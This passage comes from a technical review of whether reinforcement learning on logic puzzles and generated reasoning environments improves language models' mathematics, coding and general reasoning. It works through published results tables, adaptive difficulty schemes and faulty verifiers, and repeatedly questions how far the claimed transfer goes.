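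Puzzle verifiers can also be wrong. Enigmata, a 2025 collection of 36 puzzle families, includes a puzzle called Light Up and a navigation task that can each have several valid solutions. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the verifiers for both accepted only the stored solution. Checking answers against the puzzle's rules avoids this mistake, but the checking code can still contain errors. In *AutoLogi* (2025), where a language model writes this code for each puzzle, about 3% of the checks gave wrong results.

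### The early evidence

The solver dropped the assumption about Ana once it led to a contradiction. People do much the same when they look for a proof or try a substitution in an equation, so researchers expected practice on puzzles to help with mathematics.

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran an early test in *Logic-RL*, training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 5,000 knights-and-knaves puzzles and no mathematics. The puzzles had three to seven islanders, according to *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (2025), which reuses them. The reward depended on the answer and on whether the model put its reasoning and answer in the required places. After training, the model considered both whether an islander was a knight and whether they were a knave, summarized its findings and rechecked every statement. It also did better on problems from AIME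 and AMC, two American mathematics competitions. The training puzzles came without worked solutions, so the model didn't copy these habits from them. However, its earlier training probably included similar reasoning, and the puzzles may have brought out habits it already had.

Liu and colleagues used many more kinds of puzzle and reported more detailed results. Their main runs also left out mathematics problems, although several of the 35 tasks involve arithmetic, such as replacing letters with digits to make a sum correct. The table compares their models with the Qwen2.5 base models they started from and with Qwen's own Instruct models, which had general training as assistants.

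| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH 500 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 0.3 | 64.6 | 30.0 |
| 7B base after puzzle training | 10.0 | 71.8 | 55.0 |
| 7B Instruct | 6.3 | 76.4 | 52.5 |
| 32B base | 4.5 | 68.6 | 45.0 |
| 32B base after puzzle training | 19.6 | 82.0 | 57.5 |
| 32B Instruct | 10.0 | 82.2 | 57.5 |

The gains over the base models are large, but a base model probably loses many points by rambling or never stating a clear answer. Any training that rewards a clearly stated answer would fix some of that. On MATH 500 and AMC, puzzle training brought the models only to about the level of the Instruct models, or somewhat below it. The 32-billion-parameter model's AIME score is harder to explain this way, because it is almost twice the Instruct model's.

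In other runs, Liu and colleagues mixed the puzzles with mathematics and programming problems. This comes closer to testing what a developer would want to know, whether puzzles add anything when better training data for mathematics is available. They trained two 32-billion-parameter models for the same number of steps, one with puzzles in the mixture and one without. The puzzles raised the score on BBEH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, from 18.5 to 28.6. Scores rose only from 34.5 to 35.8 on AIME, a mathematics test, and from 39.5 to 40.7 on a programming test. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the gain was 2.3 points, or about five of its 198 questions. Liu and colleagues say that these results "strongly validate" the benefits for generalisation, but the gains outside logic are too small for that. The mathematics result can be read more favourably, because over a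 quarter of the prompts in the larger mixture were puzzles. The model therefore saw fewer mathematics problems in the same number of steps, yet scored no lower.

Enigmata's training recipe also includes mathematics, both in the worked examples the model imitated and in reinforcement learning, so its mathematics scores can't show what the puzzles contributed. It is also unclear which tasks count as mathematics. In Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. *SAT-RL* (2026) lists it among the puzzles in Enigmata's test set, while a study described below uses it as mathematics training data.

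Wong and colleagues trained a model on puzzles alone, and its average score over seven mathematics tests rose from 44.51 to 48.17. The whole gain came from three small tests. The score on AIME 2024 rose from 13.3 to 20.0, or two more problems out of 30. The model also solved three more of the 40 problems on AMC 2023, and its score on Gaokao2024, based on the Chinese university entrance exam, rose from 33.0 to 47.3 on what appears to be 91 questions. Its average on the four larger tests fell by 0.7 points. The result is weaker than it looks because the seven-test average gives each AIME problem far more weight than a problem from a test with thousands of questions.

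They also found that the gains were largest on problems of medium difficulty. Easy problems mostly need straightforward calculation, which the model could already do. The researchers suggest that the hardest problems need specialised tricks that can't be learned from puzzles.

### Four puzzles and no mathematics

These studies mostly measured pass@1, which can't show whether training made new problems solvable or only made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, designed a cleaner test. They started from OLMo3-7B-Instruct-SFT, an openly documented model that hadn't yet gone through reinforcement learning, and trained it only on four types of puzzle from Simon Tatham's collection. The player connects numbered islands in Bridges, fills in a hidden picture from row and column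 clues in Pattern, places monsters in a grid with mirrors in Undead, and divides a grid into symmetrical regions in Galaxies. The model had learned mathematics earlier, but this training had two stages and neither included mathematics.

At the start, the OLMo model solved none of the test puzzles, so if reinforcement learning had begun then, every attempt in almost every group would have failed. The researchers instead collected solutions written by DeepSeek Reasoner, kept those that passed the verifier, and trained the model to imitate them. It then solved between 22.5% and 45% of the puzzles, depending on the type.

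Reinforcement learning came next. The model earned a point for a fully correct board and partial credit equal to the cube of the weighted share of correct cells, so a half-correct board earned an eighth of a point. After this stage, the model solved between 53.5% and 79.5% of the puzzles. A parallel run from the same imitation-trained model added a bonus for unusual solutions.

The researchers tested each version on OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 olympiad-level problems, and on AIME 2025, with 32 answers to each problem.

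| Training | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@1 | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@32 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 16.0 | 9.4 | 34.0 |
| Imitation of puzzle solutions | 2.7 | 23.0 | 27.0 | 73.1 |
| Imitation, then plain reinforcement learning | 2.8 | 29.0 | 29.6 | 75.4 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with the bonus | 3.2 | 36.0 | 28.5 | 76.7 |

Puzzle training raised the number of hard problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts from 16 to 36 out of 100. This increase is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be luck. A user who asks for one answer would barely notice the difference, because even the best version is right only about 3% of the time.

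The rise in pass@32 shows that the improvement spread over many problems. If training had only made the model more reliable on the few problems it already solved fairly often, pass@32 would have stayed about the same. Maniparambil and colleagues interpret the rise as evidence that the model can now solve problems it couldn't solve before. The rise doesn't establish this, because pass@32 also increases when the model gets better at problems it could already solve occasionally. If the chance of solving a problem in one attempt rises from 1% to 3%, the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts rises from 28% to 62%.

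The largest gain on AIME came before any reinforcement learning. Imitation raised pass@1 from 9.4 to 27.0, and plain reinforcement learning added only 2.6 points. The model was imitating DeepSeek Reasoner, which reasons at length and checks its work. On OlymMATH-Hard, the OLMo model's answers went from about three reasoning steps before training to almost 20 after imitation. Some of the gain may therefore come from copying the teacher's style of reasoning rather than from the puzzles themselves. Having the model imitate the same teacher on an unrelated subject would help test this, but the researchers didn't run that comparison. They also didn't run a control with random rewards, which a later section covers.

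### What changed in the reasoning

To find out how the model's reasoning had changed, Maniparambil and colleagues split each answer into short passages at paragraph breaks and at words that often mark a change of direction, such as "Wait", "Suppose" and "Alternatively". Two DeepSeek models labelled 35,000 of these passages, agreeing on 86% of a held-out set. The researchers then trained a small model to reproduce the labels, because using the larger models on tens of thousands of long answers would have cost too much.

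The nine labels are plan, set up, enumerate, hypothesise, compute, check, backtrack, summarise and other. In the island puzzle, "suppose Ana is a knight" would be labelled "hypothesise". Working out what Ben and Cleo must then be would be "compute", comparing the result with Cleo's statement would be "check", and giving up the supposition would be "backtrack".

Before training, the model almost never hypothesised or backtracked on OlymMATH-Hard. After imitation training, it hypothesised an average of 2.02 times per answer and backtracked 0.41 times. Plain reinforcement learning then reduced these rates to 0.59 and 0.08, while the longest unbroken run of computing, checking and setting up doubled from 3.2 steps to 6.6. The model had become more persistent with its first idea and less likely to try another.

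Training on the four puzzles reduced backtracking, a skill that puzzles are supposed to teach. On the puzzles themselves, hypothesising and backtracking fell by 95% or more while the success rate rose. The researchers offer a plausible explanation: as the model learns which method works on these puzzles, a false start rarely changes the outcome, so training makes false starts less common. On hard mathematics problems, by contrast, the first approach often fails.

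In one of their examples, the task is to find the minimum of an expression in three positive variables. The model trained with plain reinforcement learning multiplied four separate lower bounds to get 480, found that the four conditions for reaching this value contradicted each other, and answered 480 anyway. The version trained with the bonus first tried making the variables equal, which gives 784. It then reconsidered and dropped that assumption, and found the correct minimum, 241 + 44√30, or about 482.

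The bonus changes the reward for correct answers only:

reward = verifier's reward + 0.1 × z

Here z measures how unusual an answer is compared with the other correct answers to the same puzzle. The researchers take the 100 tokens in the answer to which an unchanged copy of the imitation-trained model assigns the lowest probability. They average how surprising these tokens are, standardise the result within the group of correct answers, and limit z to between −2 and 2. Averaging over the whole answer wouldn't work, because an answer can run to 25,000 tokens and nearly all of those tokens are predictable. With the bonus, backtracking returned to its level after imitation training, and hypothesising returned to about 60% of its own level at that stage.

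It is less certain that this recovery explains the higher score. The bonus version solved 16 problems that the plain version missed, but missed nine that the plain version solved. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time. The researchers also chose the bonus version's checkpoint by its mathematics score, which makes that score look better than it would on new problems. On the 16 problems, three of the 24 correct answers contained a hypothesis and a backtrack close together, compared with eight of the 488 wrong answers. The pattern was much more common among correct answers, but that difference depends on just three answers, and the other 21 were correct without it. Maniparambil and colleagues acknowledge that the labels can't prove what caused the gain.

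The bonus version was better at mathematics but worse at the puzzles it had practised. Averaged over the four types, it solved 56.8% of the puzzles, compared with 63.8% for the plain version. A developer who chose between them by their puzzle scores would have picked the version that was worse at mathematics.

### Code and other puzzles

If puzzles improve reasoning in general, they should also help with programming. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can One Domain Help Others?* by training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base and Instruct models on knights and knaves, on logic-grid puzzles from the Logic Puzzle Baron collection, or on both. The logic-grid puzzles had no answer key, so DeepSeek-R1 supplied the answers, and the verifier could reward a wrong answer if it matched one of DeepSeek-R1's mistakes. The code score below is the average of two programming tests. Zebra puzzles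 are logic-grid puzzles in which clues show who lives in which house and what they own.

| Starting model | Puzzles in training | MATH 500 | Code | Knights and knaves | Zebra puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | none | 56.40 | 67.46 | 17.86 | 0.27 |
| Base | knights and knaves | 68.40 | 56.09 | 94.29 | 30.69 |
| Base | logic grids | 69.00 | 68.00 | 16.60 | 34.60 |
| Base | both | 67.60 | 71.35 | 89.29 | 34.66 |
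| Instruct | none | 69.00 | 72.87 | 10.14 | 31.50 |
| Instruct | knights and knaves | 73.20 | 68.60 | 99.14 | 17.91 |
| Instruct | logic grids | 69.40 | 67.25 | 14.00 | 36.20 |
| Instruct | both | 72.40 | 71.25 | 83.29 | 36.62 |

(For the Instruct model trained on knights and knaves, the paper gives a code average of 62.60, but its two test scores average 68.60.)

MATH 500 scores rose in every run, though by only 0.4 points in one. Coding scores fell in four of the six runs, hardly changed in another, and clearly improved only when the base model was trained on both kinds of puzzle. Li and colleagues conclude that the benefit of puzzles does not extend to coding, and suggest that the puzzles' fixed format is partly why.

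Training on one kind of puzzle didn't reliably help with another either. Training on knights and knaves brought the Instruct model to 99% on those puzzles but nearly halved its score on zebra puzzles. The base model's zebra score rose from 0.27 to 30.69 after knights and knaves training, but it rose about as much, to 31.24, after training on programming problems alone. The base model had probably been failing to give its answers in a form the test could read, since the Instruct model already scored 31.50 before this training.

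*PuzzleCraft* (Jeddi, Karaimer and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with models that take images as well as text. Its puzzles are made from photographs and need no human labels. In Jigsaw, the model puts shuffled tiles back in order. In PatchFit, it chooses the piece missing from a picture, and in Rotation, it identifies how far the image has been turned. The table shows how Qwen2.5-VL-7B did after different kinds of training, both on the three puzzles and on average across nine ordinary tests of visual and mathematical reasoning.

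| Training | Jigsaw | PatchFit | Rotation | Nine other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.59 | 21.2 | 53.3 | 64.88 |
| Jigsaw | 36.65 | 21.7 | 33.9 | 67.78 |
| PatchFit | 17.88 | 62.6 | 51.8 | 64.80 |
| Rotation | 25.55 | 20.9 | 70.8 | 67.21 |
| All three | 36.83 | 48.6 | 83.2 | 67.01 |

Training on one puzzle raised the model's score on that puzzle, but its scores on the others stayed the same or fell. Jigsaw training cut the Rotation score from 53.3 to 33.9. Yet the Jigsaw-trained model gained almost three points on the nine other tests, and the Rotation-trained model gained over two. It seems odd that Jigsaw training helped with questions about charts or geometry but not with telling which way up a photograph is.

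### What carries over

These results make more sense if what carries over is mainly a way of writing out reasoning, such as working in steps, checking the result and stating a clear answer. The methods for solving a particular puzzle would not carry over. Careful written reasoning helps on mathematics tests, so scores on them improve. Turning an image the right way up or solving a zebra puzzle requires its own method, and practice on a different puzzle may even make the model more likely to use the wrong one.

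*PuzzleCraft* offers some support for this. On six of the tests, Jeddi and colleagues also asked the models to answer directly, without writing any reasoning. The untrained model averaged 74.90 this way but only 72.91 when it had to reason first. The Jigsaw-trained model scored 75.23 directly and 75.70 with reasoning. So most of its apparent 2.8-point gain with reasoning comes from reasoning no longer lowering its score, and its best score is only 0.8 points above the untrained model's direct score. Plain Jigsaw training reached only 73.44, and the rest of the improvement came from weighting certain puzzles more heavily and from an additional reward for reasoning that agrees with the final answer.

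Some of the losses on code may also have more to do with format than with reasoning. When Li and colleagues gave the base model trained on knights and knaves a differently worded prompt, its score on MBPP, one of the two programming tests, rose from 51.8 to 64.4, close to its score before training. The other programming score recovered much less. The prompt mattered even more for the Instruct model, which scored 73.2 on MATH 500 with the prompt it had trained on and 1.8 with Qwen's standard one. A change of wording wouldn't remove that much mathematical ability, so the model was probably giving its answers in a form that the test didn't recognise. Since the prompt alone can change a score by about 70 points, a reported transfer of four or five points is weak evidence of better reasoning.

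This explanation also fits the findings on difficulty, because better habits help most on problems where the model has already learned the mathematics but tends to make mistakes in its reasoning. Wong and colleagues saw little benefit on the hardest problems, while Maniparambil and colleagues, using a different measure, reported their main gain there. At pass@1, Maniparambil and colleagues also found much less improvement on OlymMATH-Hard (under two points) than on the easier AIME problems (about 19).

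If this is right, puzzles should help less once a model already reasons well. Limited evidence supports this. The largest gains in these studies came from base models and from a model that had never gone through reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues' Instruct models gained at most 4.2 points on MATH 500, compared with up to 12.6 for the base models. When Liu and colleagues added puzzles to training data that already included mathematics, AIME scores rose by 1.3 points. None of these studies tested a leading model, and the largest text model had 32 billion parameters.

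The habits account doesn't explain why SynLogic's 32-billion-parameter model scored almost twice as high on AIME as an Instruct model that could already write out its reasoning. The SynLogic model may have learned something about searching for a solution that ordinary assistant training doesn't teach, or the arithmetic in some of the 35 tasks may have helped directly.

Training on a variety of puzzles might also help, because a model that practises only one can do well with a method that fits only that puzzle. In *LogicPuzzleRL*, training on all seven puzzle types gave a mathematics average of 48.17, compared with 46.82 for the best single type. However, the mixture in *PuzzleCraft* did slightly worse on the nine other tests than Jigsaw alone, and in the cross-domain study, training on knights and knaves alone gave slightly better results on MATH 500 than training on both kinds of puzzle.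 These experiments used only two, three or seven types of puzzle, which is too few to settle whether variety helps.

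## What do large collections of generated reasoning environments add?

Several groups have built collections of 50 to 520 environments, which allow a better test of whether variety helps. The groups also had to find a way to keep each task at a difficulty the current model can learn from, because nobody can adjust hundreds of settings by hand during training.

### What an environment contains

Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) wrote by hand the 400 environments in *RLVE* (reinforcement learning with adaptive verifiable environments), taking ideas from programming contests, mathematics, optimisation, textbook algorithms and logic puzzles. Each environment has an input template as well as a generator and a verifier, and its difficulty level is a whole number from 0 upwards.

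In the sorting environment, the template asks the model to put a list of numbers in ascending order, with a blank for the list. At level d, the generator fills the blank with roughly 3 × 1.1ᵈ random numbers. That is three numbers at level 0, about eight at level 10 and about 20 at level 20. The verifier sorts the list itself and scores the answer as follows:

- −1 if it can't read the answer as a list of numbers
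- −0.5 if the list has the wrong length
- (x/N)¹⁰ otherwise, where x of the N numbers are in the right position

Suppose the list is 52, 7, 31, 18, 64, 25, 40, 11.

| Answer | Positions right | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 7 11 18 25 31 40 52 64 | 8 of 8 | 1 |
| 7 11 18 31 25 40 52 64 | 6 of 8 | 0.056 |
| 11 18 25 31 40 52 64 7 | 0 of 8 | 0 |
| 7 11 18 25 31 40 52 | wrong length | −0.5 |
| "The list is now sorted." | unreadable | −1 |

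The tenth power leaves a near miss with almost no reward, which gives the model a strong incentive to get the whole list right. Wrong answers still get different scores, so the model can learn from a group in which every answer is wrong. But the ranking is crude. The fourth answer omits only the last number, yet it scores below the third, which has every number in the wrong place.

Zeng and colleagues regard the environments as teaching tools, much as schools teach long multiplication to children who own calculators. A program can sort eight numbers instantly, but the model has to do such tasks without running code, while the verifier may run any program. Some generators start from the answer. To set an integration problem, the generator invents a function, differentiates it and shows the model only the derivative. The verifier differentiates the model's answer and compares the result with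 that derivative, so no program has to integrate anything.

### Adapting the difficulty

Training in each environment starts at level 0. The training program counts how many answers are correct at the highest level in use. After enough attempts (eight times the number of answers per problem, so 128 if the model writes 16), it calculates the accuracy. If the accuracy is at least 90%, the highest level goes up by one. Otherwise it stays the same. The count restarts in both cases.

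Each new problem comes from a level chosen at random from the current range, which holds at most four levels. The range starts at level 0, grows to 0–3, then moves up to 1–4, 2–5 and so on. Every environment has its own range, which never moves back down, even if the model gets worse at the problems.

The model learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same reward. When it is right 90% of the time, this happens in only about one in five groups of 16, assuming that the answers are independent, so it can still learn from most groups. Once it reaches this 90% threshold, the new top level gives it harder problems.

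To test how fixed difficulty affects training, Zeng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on sorting with three fixed ranges. With levels 0–1, the model soon mastered every list, the share of problems with mixed rewards fell to zero, and learning stopped. With levels 0–100, most problems were too hard for the model to learn from. This is unsurprising, because the formula gives lists of about 350 numbers at level 50 and about 41,000 at level 100, and no sensible developer would choose such a range. The 0–20 range is a fairer comparison. It covered the same levels as the test, an advantage a developer wouldn't normally have, but the adaptive run still did as well or better.

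No single fixed range of difficulty suits many environments, because a level means something different in each. At level 10, the model has to sort about eight numbers, find a route through 13 points or minimise a polynomial of degree 22. The researchers trained four models on 256 environments at once with adaptive difficulty. After 400 steps, the highest levels ranged from 0 to 12, so in some environments a model had never got past the easiest problems. Training on a fixed range of 0–20 gave worse results for all four models, partly because that range included many levels that no model had reached and the problems were too hard. A tougher comparison would have given each environment its own fixed range, based on the levels that the adaptive run reached.

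Stojanovski and colleagues tried a simpler version on one Reasoning Gym task, spelling words backwards. Training began with three-letter words, and the words got longer whenever the model's performance exceeded 70% over 20 steps. The model learned faster than one that saw all lengths from the start, and it ended up better even on the longest words.

### Transfer between kinds of task

Stojanovski and colleagues also used Reasoning Gym to measure transfer, by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one category of tasks at a time and testing it on others. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with a dash where they report no result. In the ARC tasks, the model works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

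| Tested on | Before training | Trained on algebra | Trained on algorithms | Trained on logic | Trained on games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8 | – | 52.9 | – | 45.6 |
| Algorithms | 13.5 | 20.7 | – | 16.4 | – |
| Arithmetic | 29.6 | 46.1 | 45.2 | – | – |
| ARC | 6.5 | 4.2 | – | – | 4.3 |
| Cognition | 11.6 | – | – | 24.9 | 24.7 |
| Games | 8.4 | 9.2 | – | 7.6 | – |
| Geometry | 0.8 | – | 23.2 | – | 6.8 |
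| Graphs | 19.8 | – | – | 28.9 | 22.5 |

Scores rose in 13 of the 16 pairs. The largest gain was 29.1 points, in algebra after training on algorithmic tasks. ARC scores fell by just over two points after training on algebra or games. The model could solve few ARC tasks before training, so this drop was about a third of its original score.

The researchers conclude that the training develops reasoning skills that reach far beyond the tasks practised. But the games column suggests a less interesting explanation for part of the gains. The model made little progress on games during training, yet its algebra score rose by 21.8 points, so the gain can't have come from skill at games. The model probably learned something that all the tasks share, such as putting the answer in the required form, which earned a separate reward and which it learned within the first steps. Answer format may also explain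 much of the low geometry score before training, since the model scored only 0.8% in geometry but solved almost half of the problems in MATH, a large set of competition problems.

Transfer within a category was smaller. For each of five categories, the researchers kept one task out of training and tested the model three times on 50 problems from that task. Scores rose from 5.0 to 16.7 in algebra and from 89.7 to 96.0 in arithmetic. In cognition, they rose by two points, or one problem in 50. In games, the score rose from zero to 3.3, or about five correct answers out of 150. The researchers take this as a sign that training can create entirely new abilities, but so few correct answers are weak evidence for that claim.

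The tests outside the collection were much larger. Here the researchers trained two 3-billion-parameter models on algebra, arithmetic and geometry together.

| Model | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | MATH before | MATH after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 77.1 | 77.6 | 45.1 | 46.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 76.2 | 76.7 | 48.5 | 58.2 |

Each score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, has a standard error of almost 1.2 points, so a gain of 0.5 could easily be due to chance. The standard error on MATH is about 0.7 points, so the Llama model's gain of 1.1 could also be due to chance, but the Qwen model's gain of 9.7 is too large for chance to explain.

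The Qwen model may have improved on MATH but not on GSM8K because the GSM8K prompts contained eight worked examples and the MATH prompts contained none. Examples show a model how to set out an answer, so if training mainly taught the Qwen model to do this without them, its score would rise only on MATH. The Llama model may have gained less because it already set out its answers acceptably, or because it learned less from the tasks, although it trained for 800 steps and the Qwen model for only 600. Training each model with rewards for format alone would help distinguish these explanations. The results do show that the same training data can raise one model's score by ten points and that of another model of the same size by about one.

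### The number of environments

A single generator can produce as many problems as training needs, so Zeng and colleagues could vary the number of environments while keeping the amount of data and the rest of the training the same. They set aside 50 of their 400 environments and trained on one, four, 16 or 256 of the others. The single environment was multiplication, and each larger set contained all the smaller ones. All four models did better on the 50 held-out environments as the number of training environments grew.

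This is the best evidence so far that variety matters, but some of the held-out environments closely resemble training environments. The held-out set includes CountdownClose, SkyscraperPuzzle and MinimumSpanningTree, while the training set of 256 includes CountdownEqual, SkyscraperSumPuzzle and MinimumSpanningTreeCounting. None of these three training environments is in the set of 16. A larger training set is more likely to contain something similar to each test task, so scores could rise even if the model learned only methods for particular families of problem. The same difficulty arose with IFBench, where some "unseen" constraints resembled the training ones.

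He, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *RESYN*, ran a similar experiment with environments written by a language model. They kept the training set at about 16,000 problems and varied how many environments the problems came from. They evaluated the model they trained on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of 23 kinds of reasoning task, where it had scored 65.9 before training.

| Environments | Problems from each | BBH score |
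|---|---|---|
| 25 | 640 | 71.2 |
| 100 | 160 | 69.9 |
| 400 | 40 | 75.2 |

Going from 25 environments to 100 lowered the score slightly, and going to 400 raised it by more than five points. These appear to be single runs with randomly chosen environments, so the small fall may be chance. The rise is less likely to be chance, but some of it may come from covering the test better. The topics for the environments came from a language model that had been shown one problem from each BBH task, and 400 environments cover more of those topics than 25 do.

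### Results on outside benchmarks

For the main result in *RLVE*, Zeng and colleagues started with ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model that its developers had already trained until it stopped improving. That earlier training had used about 136,000 checkable problems and more than 20,000 hours on H100 processors. Training the model for about 1,100 more hours on all 400 environments raised its average over six benchmarks by 3.37 points. Continuing with the old problems instead for 3,600 hours raised the average by only 0.49 points.

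The comparison shows that new tasks help a model more than tasks it has exhausted, but not that the new tasks have to be generated environments. A fresh set of ordinary mathematics problems might also have helped. Another team produced the model that continued on the old problems, so the two runs may have differed in more than their data.

A second experiment compares the environments with good data that the model hadn't used. DeepMath-103K contains about 103,000 difficult mathematics problems with known answers. The researchers trained OpenThinker3-1.5B, which had not yet had reinforcement learning on reasoning, on either these problems or the 400 environments, with the same settings. Training on the environments gave an average score about two points higher. Part of this lead is expected, because two of the six benchmarks test programming and logic, which DeepMath-103K doesn't cover. But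 the environments also gave better results on two of the mathematics benchmarks and similar results on AIME, which is more impressive because they include no competition mathematics problems with reference answers. According to the researchers, DeepMath-103K took about $138,000 and 127,000 GPU-hours to build. They consider their own collection far cheaper, though it took a lot of skilled labour.

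A program can check the answers in all six benchmarks. For example, AIME answers are whole numbers, and LiveCodeBench runs the model's code against tests. Zeng and colleagues call them "real-world reasoning benchmarks", but like the training tasks, they have definite answers, which most requests to an assistant lack. The researchers leave environments for tasks such as creative writing to future work, partly because it is unclear how to control the difficulty of a task with no clear structure.

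The same approach works with images. For *TRON*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) wrote 520 environments that draw a chart, diagram or puzzle and ask a question about it, and used the RLVE rule to adjust the difficulty. Training raised three models' average scores on outside benchmarks by 2.5 to 3.1 points. One of them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, gained 2.5 points, while in *PuzzleCraft* it gained almost three points from jigsaws alone. The two papers used different benchmarks, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no evidence that 520 environments are much better than one well-chosen puzzle.

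### Environments written by a language model

Writing hundreds of environments takes a long time, so He and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They began with about 100 keywords, such as "graph coloring" and "date calculation", and had Claude write eight environments in Python for each. Claude then reviewed the code. An environment could pass only if its verifier could check an answer without a stored solution, or if its task was easy for a program but hard to do by hand. Claude also checked sample questions for missing information and loopholes. Environments that failed were revised and reviewed again.

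The last filter tested each environment's difficulty setting. Claude tried problems at five levels, and an environment stayed only if Claude's success rate fell significantly as the level rose. This removed tasks that Claude always or never solved. Of roughly 800 environments, 418 remained.

In one of these environments, the model must get from the top left to the bottom right of a grid of numbers, moving only right or down, by the path with the smallest sum.

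```
2 7 3 1
5 1 8 4
3 6 2 9
1 4 7 2
```

A solver who always steps to the neighbour with the smaller number follows 2, 5, 1, 6, 2, 7, 2, which adds up to 25. The path with the smallest sum goes straight down and then right (2, 5, 3, 1, 4, 7, 2) and adds up to 24, so the solver has to look more than one step ahead. The verifier computes the minimum sum itself, cell by cell, and compares it with the model's answer, but doesn't require the path.

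Training on these environments raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 65.9 to 75.2 on BBH, from 82.3 to 91.4 on GSM8K and from 9.8 to 14.0 on AIME 2024. The BBH gain fell from 9.3 points to 2.8 when the prompt included three worked examples, with the untrained model scoring 70.4 and the trained one 73.2. As with Reasoning Gym, training may partly have replaced what examples provide. On BBEH, a harder version of BBH, the score rose from 11.2 to 14.3. The researchers call this a 27% relative improvement, but always giving each task's most common answer would score 13.1.

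They also tested whether code is necessary. In one variant, Claude wrote a program to compute a reference answer, and in another it worked out the answer in words. Training with verifiers gave 75.2 on BBH, compared with 74.9 for computed answers and 68.8 for answers worked out in words. Using a program to produce the reward evidently matters, but whether the program checks the answer or solves the problem makes little difference. On BBEH, however, the three variants scored within half a point of each other.

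Zeng and colleagues had also tried having leading models write environments, but went back to writing them by hand. The models' questions were sometimes ambiguous, their generators unreliable and their verifiers too prone to errors on unusual answers. In *ReSyn*, Claude wrote, reviewed and test-solved the environments, so a mistake that Claude tends to overlook could get past every stage.

### Faulty environments

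People make such mistakes too. In *REASONING CORE*, Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026) used language models to search existing collections for errors, then confirmed the findings by hand. They found serious faults in 13 of Reasoning Gym's 105 tasks and in nine of the generators in SynLogic, the collection Liu and colleagues built for their puzzle experiments. One Reasoning Gym scorer gives full marks to any non-empty answer. SynLogic's version of futoshiki, a number puzzle with "greater than" and "less than" signs between cells, chooses each sign at random, regardless of the solution. With four signs, only one puzzle in 16 has a stored solution that obeys them all.

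A verifier that accepts every answer or rejects every answer may do little harm in reinforcement learning. All the answers in a group get the same reward, which wastes computation but teaches the model nothing. Consistent mistakes are more dangerous, because a model can learn them. For example, SynLogic's arithmetic task evaluates repeated powers from left to right, so it computes 2\*\*3\*\*2 as 64, while the usual right-to-left convention gives 512. A model trained on this task gets more reward if it adopts the wrong convention.

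Yang and colleagues checked their environments before training, with four samples at each of four difficulty levels. They rewrote 18 of the 520 because problems failed to generate, images came out blank or verifiers misjudged a test answer. They also confirmed that higher levels were harder, as an untrained model solved 72.8% of problems at level 0 and 41.3% at level 9. These checks catch broken programs, but they wouldn't catch the error with powers, because that program runs without trouble.

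### Supervised training and full training mixtures

Generated problems come with answers, so a developer can also train a model to imitate those answers, without reinforcement learning. Sileo and colleagues designed their 50 generators with this in mind. Because the model doesn't have to write many attempts at each problem, it can train on many more problems with the same amount of computation. A faulty scorer does no harm in this kind of training, but the model learns to imitate any wrong solutions the generator has stored.

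Their experiment also isolates the effect of such a collection within a larger training mixture, which is rare. They continued training SmolLM3-3B-Base on web text and on Dolci, the instruction data published with the OLMo 3 models. In other runs, generated problems replaced 20% of this data, with the number of training steps unchanged. The table shows averages over five runs of each kind. DROP asks questions about a passage that often require counting or arithmetic, and LogiQA asks logic questions. ARC-Challenge asks school science questions and is unrelated to the ARC grids. The BBH column covers only that benchmark's algorithmic tasks.

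| Generated data | DROP | LogiQA | ARC-Challenge | BBH | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1 | 46.8 | 50.7 | 43.6 | 42.9 |
| Reasoning Core | 41.7 | 47.8 | 51.3 | 45.3 | 43.6 |
| Reasoning Gym | 39.2 | 46.7 | 51.1 | 40.7 | 44.2 |
| SynLogic | 32.5 | 47.1 | 49.7 | 41.6 | 42.9 |

The largest gain was 8.6 points, on DROP. No other score rose by more than two points, and Reasoning Gym and SynLogic both lowered the BBH score. Some of the DROP gain may come from practice in giving short answers, because DROP measures how closely an answer's words match a short reference. But SynLogic's data brought no gain on DROP, so not all puzzle data has this effect.

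These results complicate the suggestion that puzzles mainly teach a model to write out its reasoning carefully. The model in this experiment was trained to give only the final answer, and it still improved. When the researchers added correct step-by-step traces for some tasks, such as each move in a search for the shortest route, the results got worse. Shortening the traces didn't help. The researchers suggest that the model may learn more from a problem's overall structure than from copying the individual steps of an algorithm.

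They also tested whether training on only the best tasks works better. They ranked Reasoning Gym's tasks by how much each one helped on a separate part of BBH, and trained on the top 50. LogiQA scores improved, but most other results were worse than with the full collection. The ranking also changed from one model family to another, so a task that helps one model may be a poor choice for another. For SynLogic's tasks, the ranking for a small OLMo model was closer to the reverse of the SmolLM2 models' ranking than to the ranking itself.

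Published results from training mixtures that include such tasks seldom show what the tasks contributed. The 136,000 problems used to train ProRL-1.5B-v2, for example, cover mathematics, programming, logic, science and instruction following, and the model's scores reflect all of them. Measuring the contribution of the logic problems would require training a second model without them. Liu and colleagues made this kind of comparison with mixtures that included or left out SynLogic's puzzles.

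### Teaching a procedure the model doesn't have

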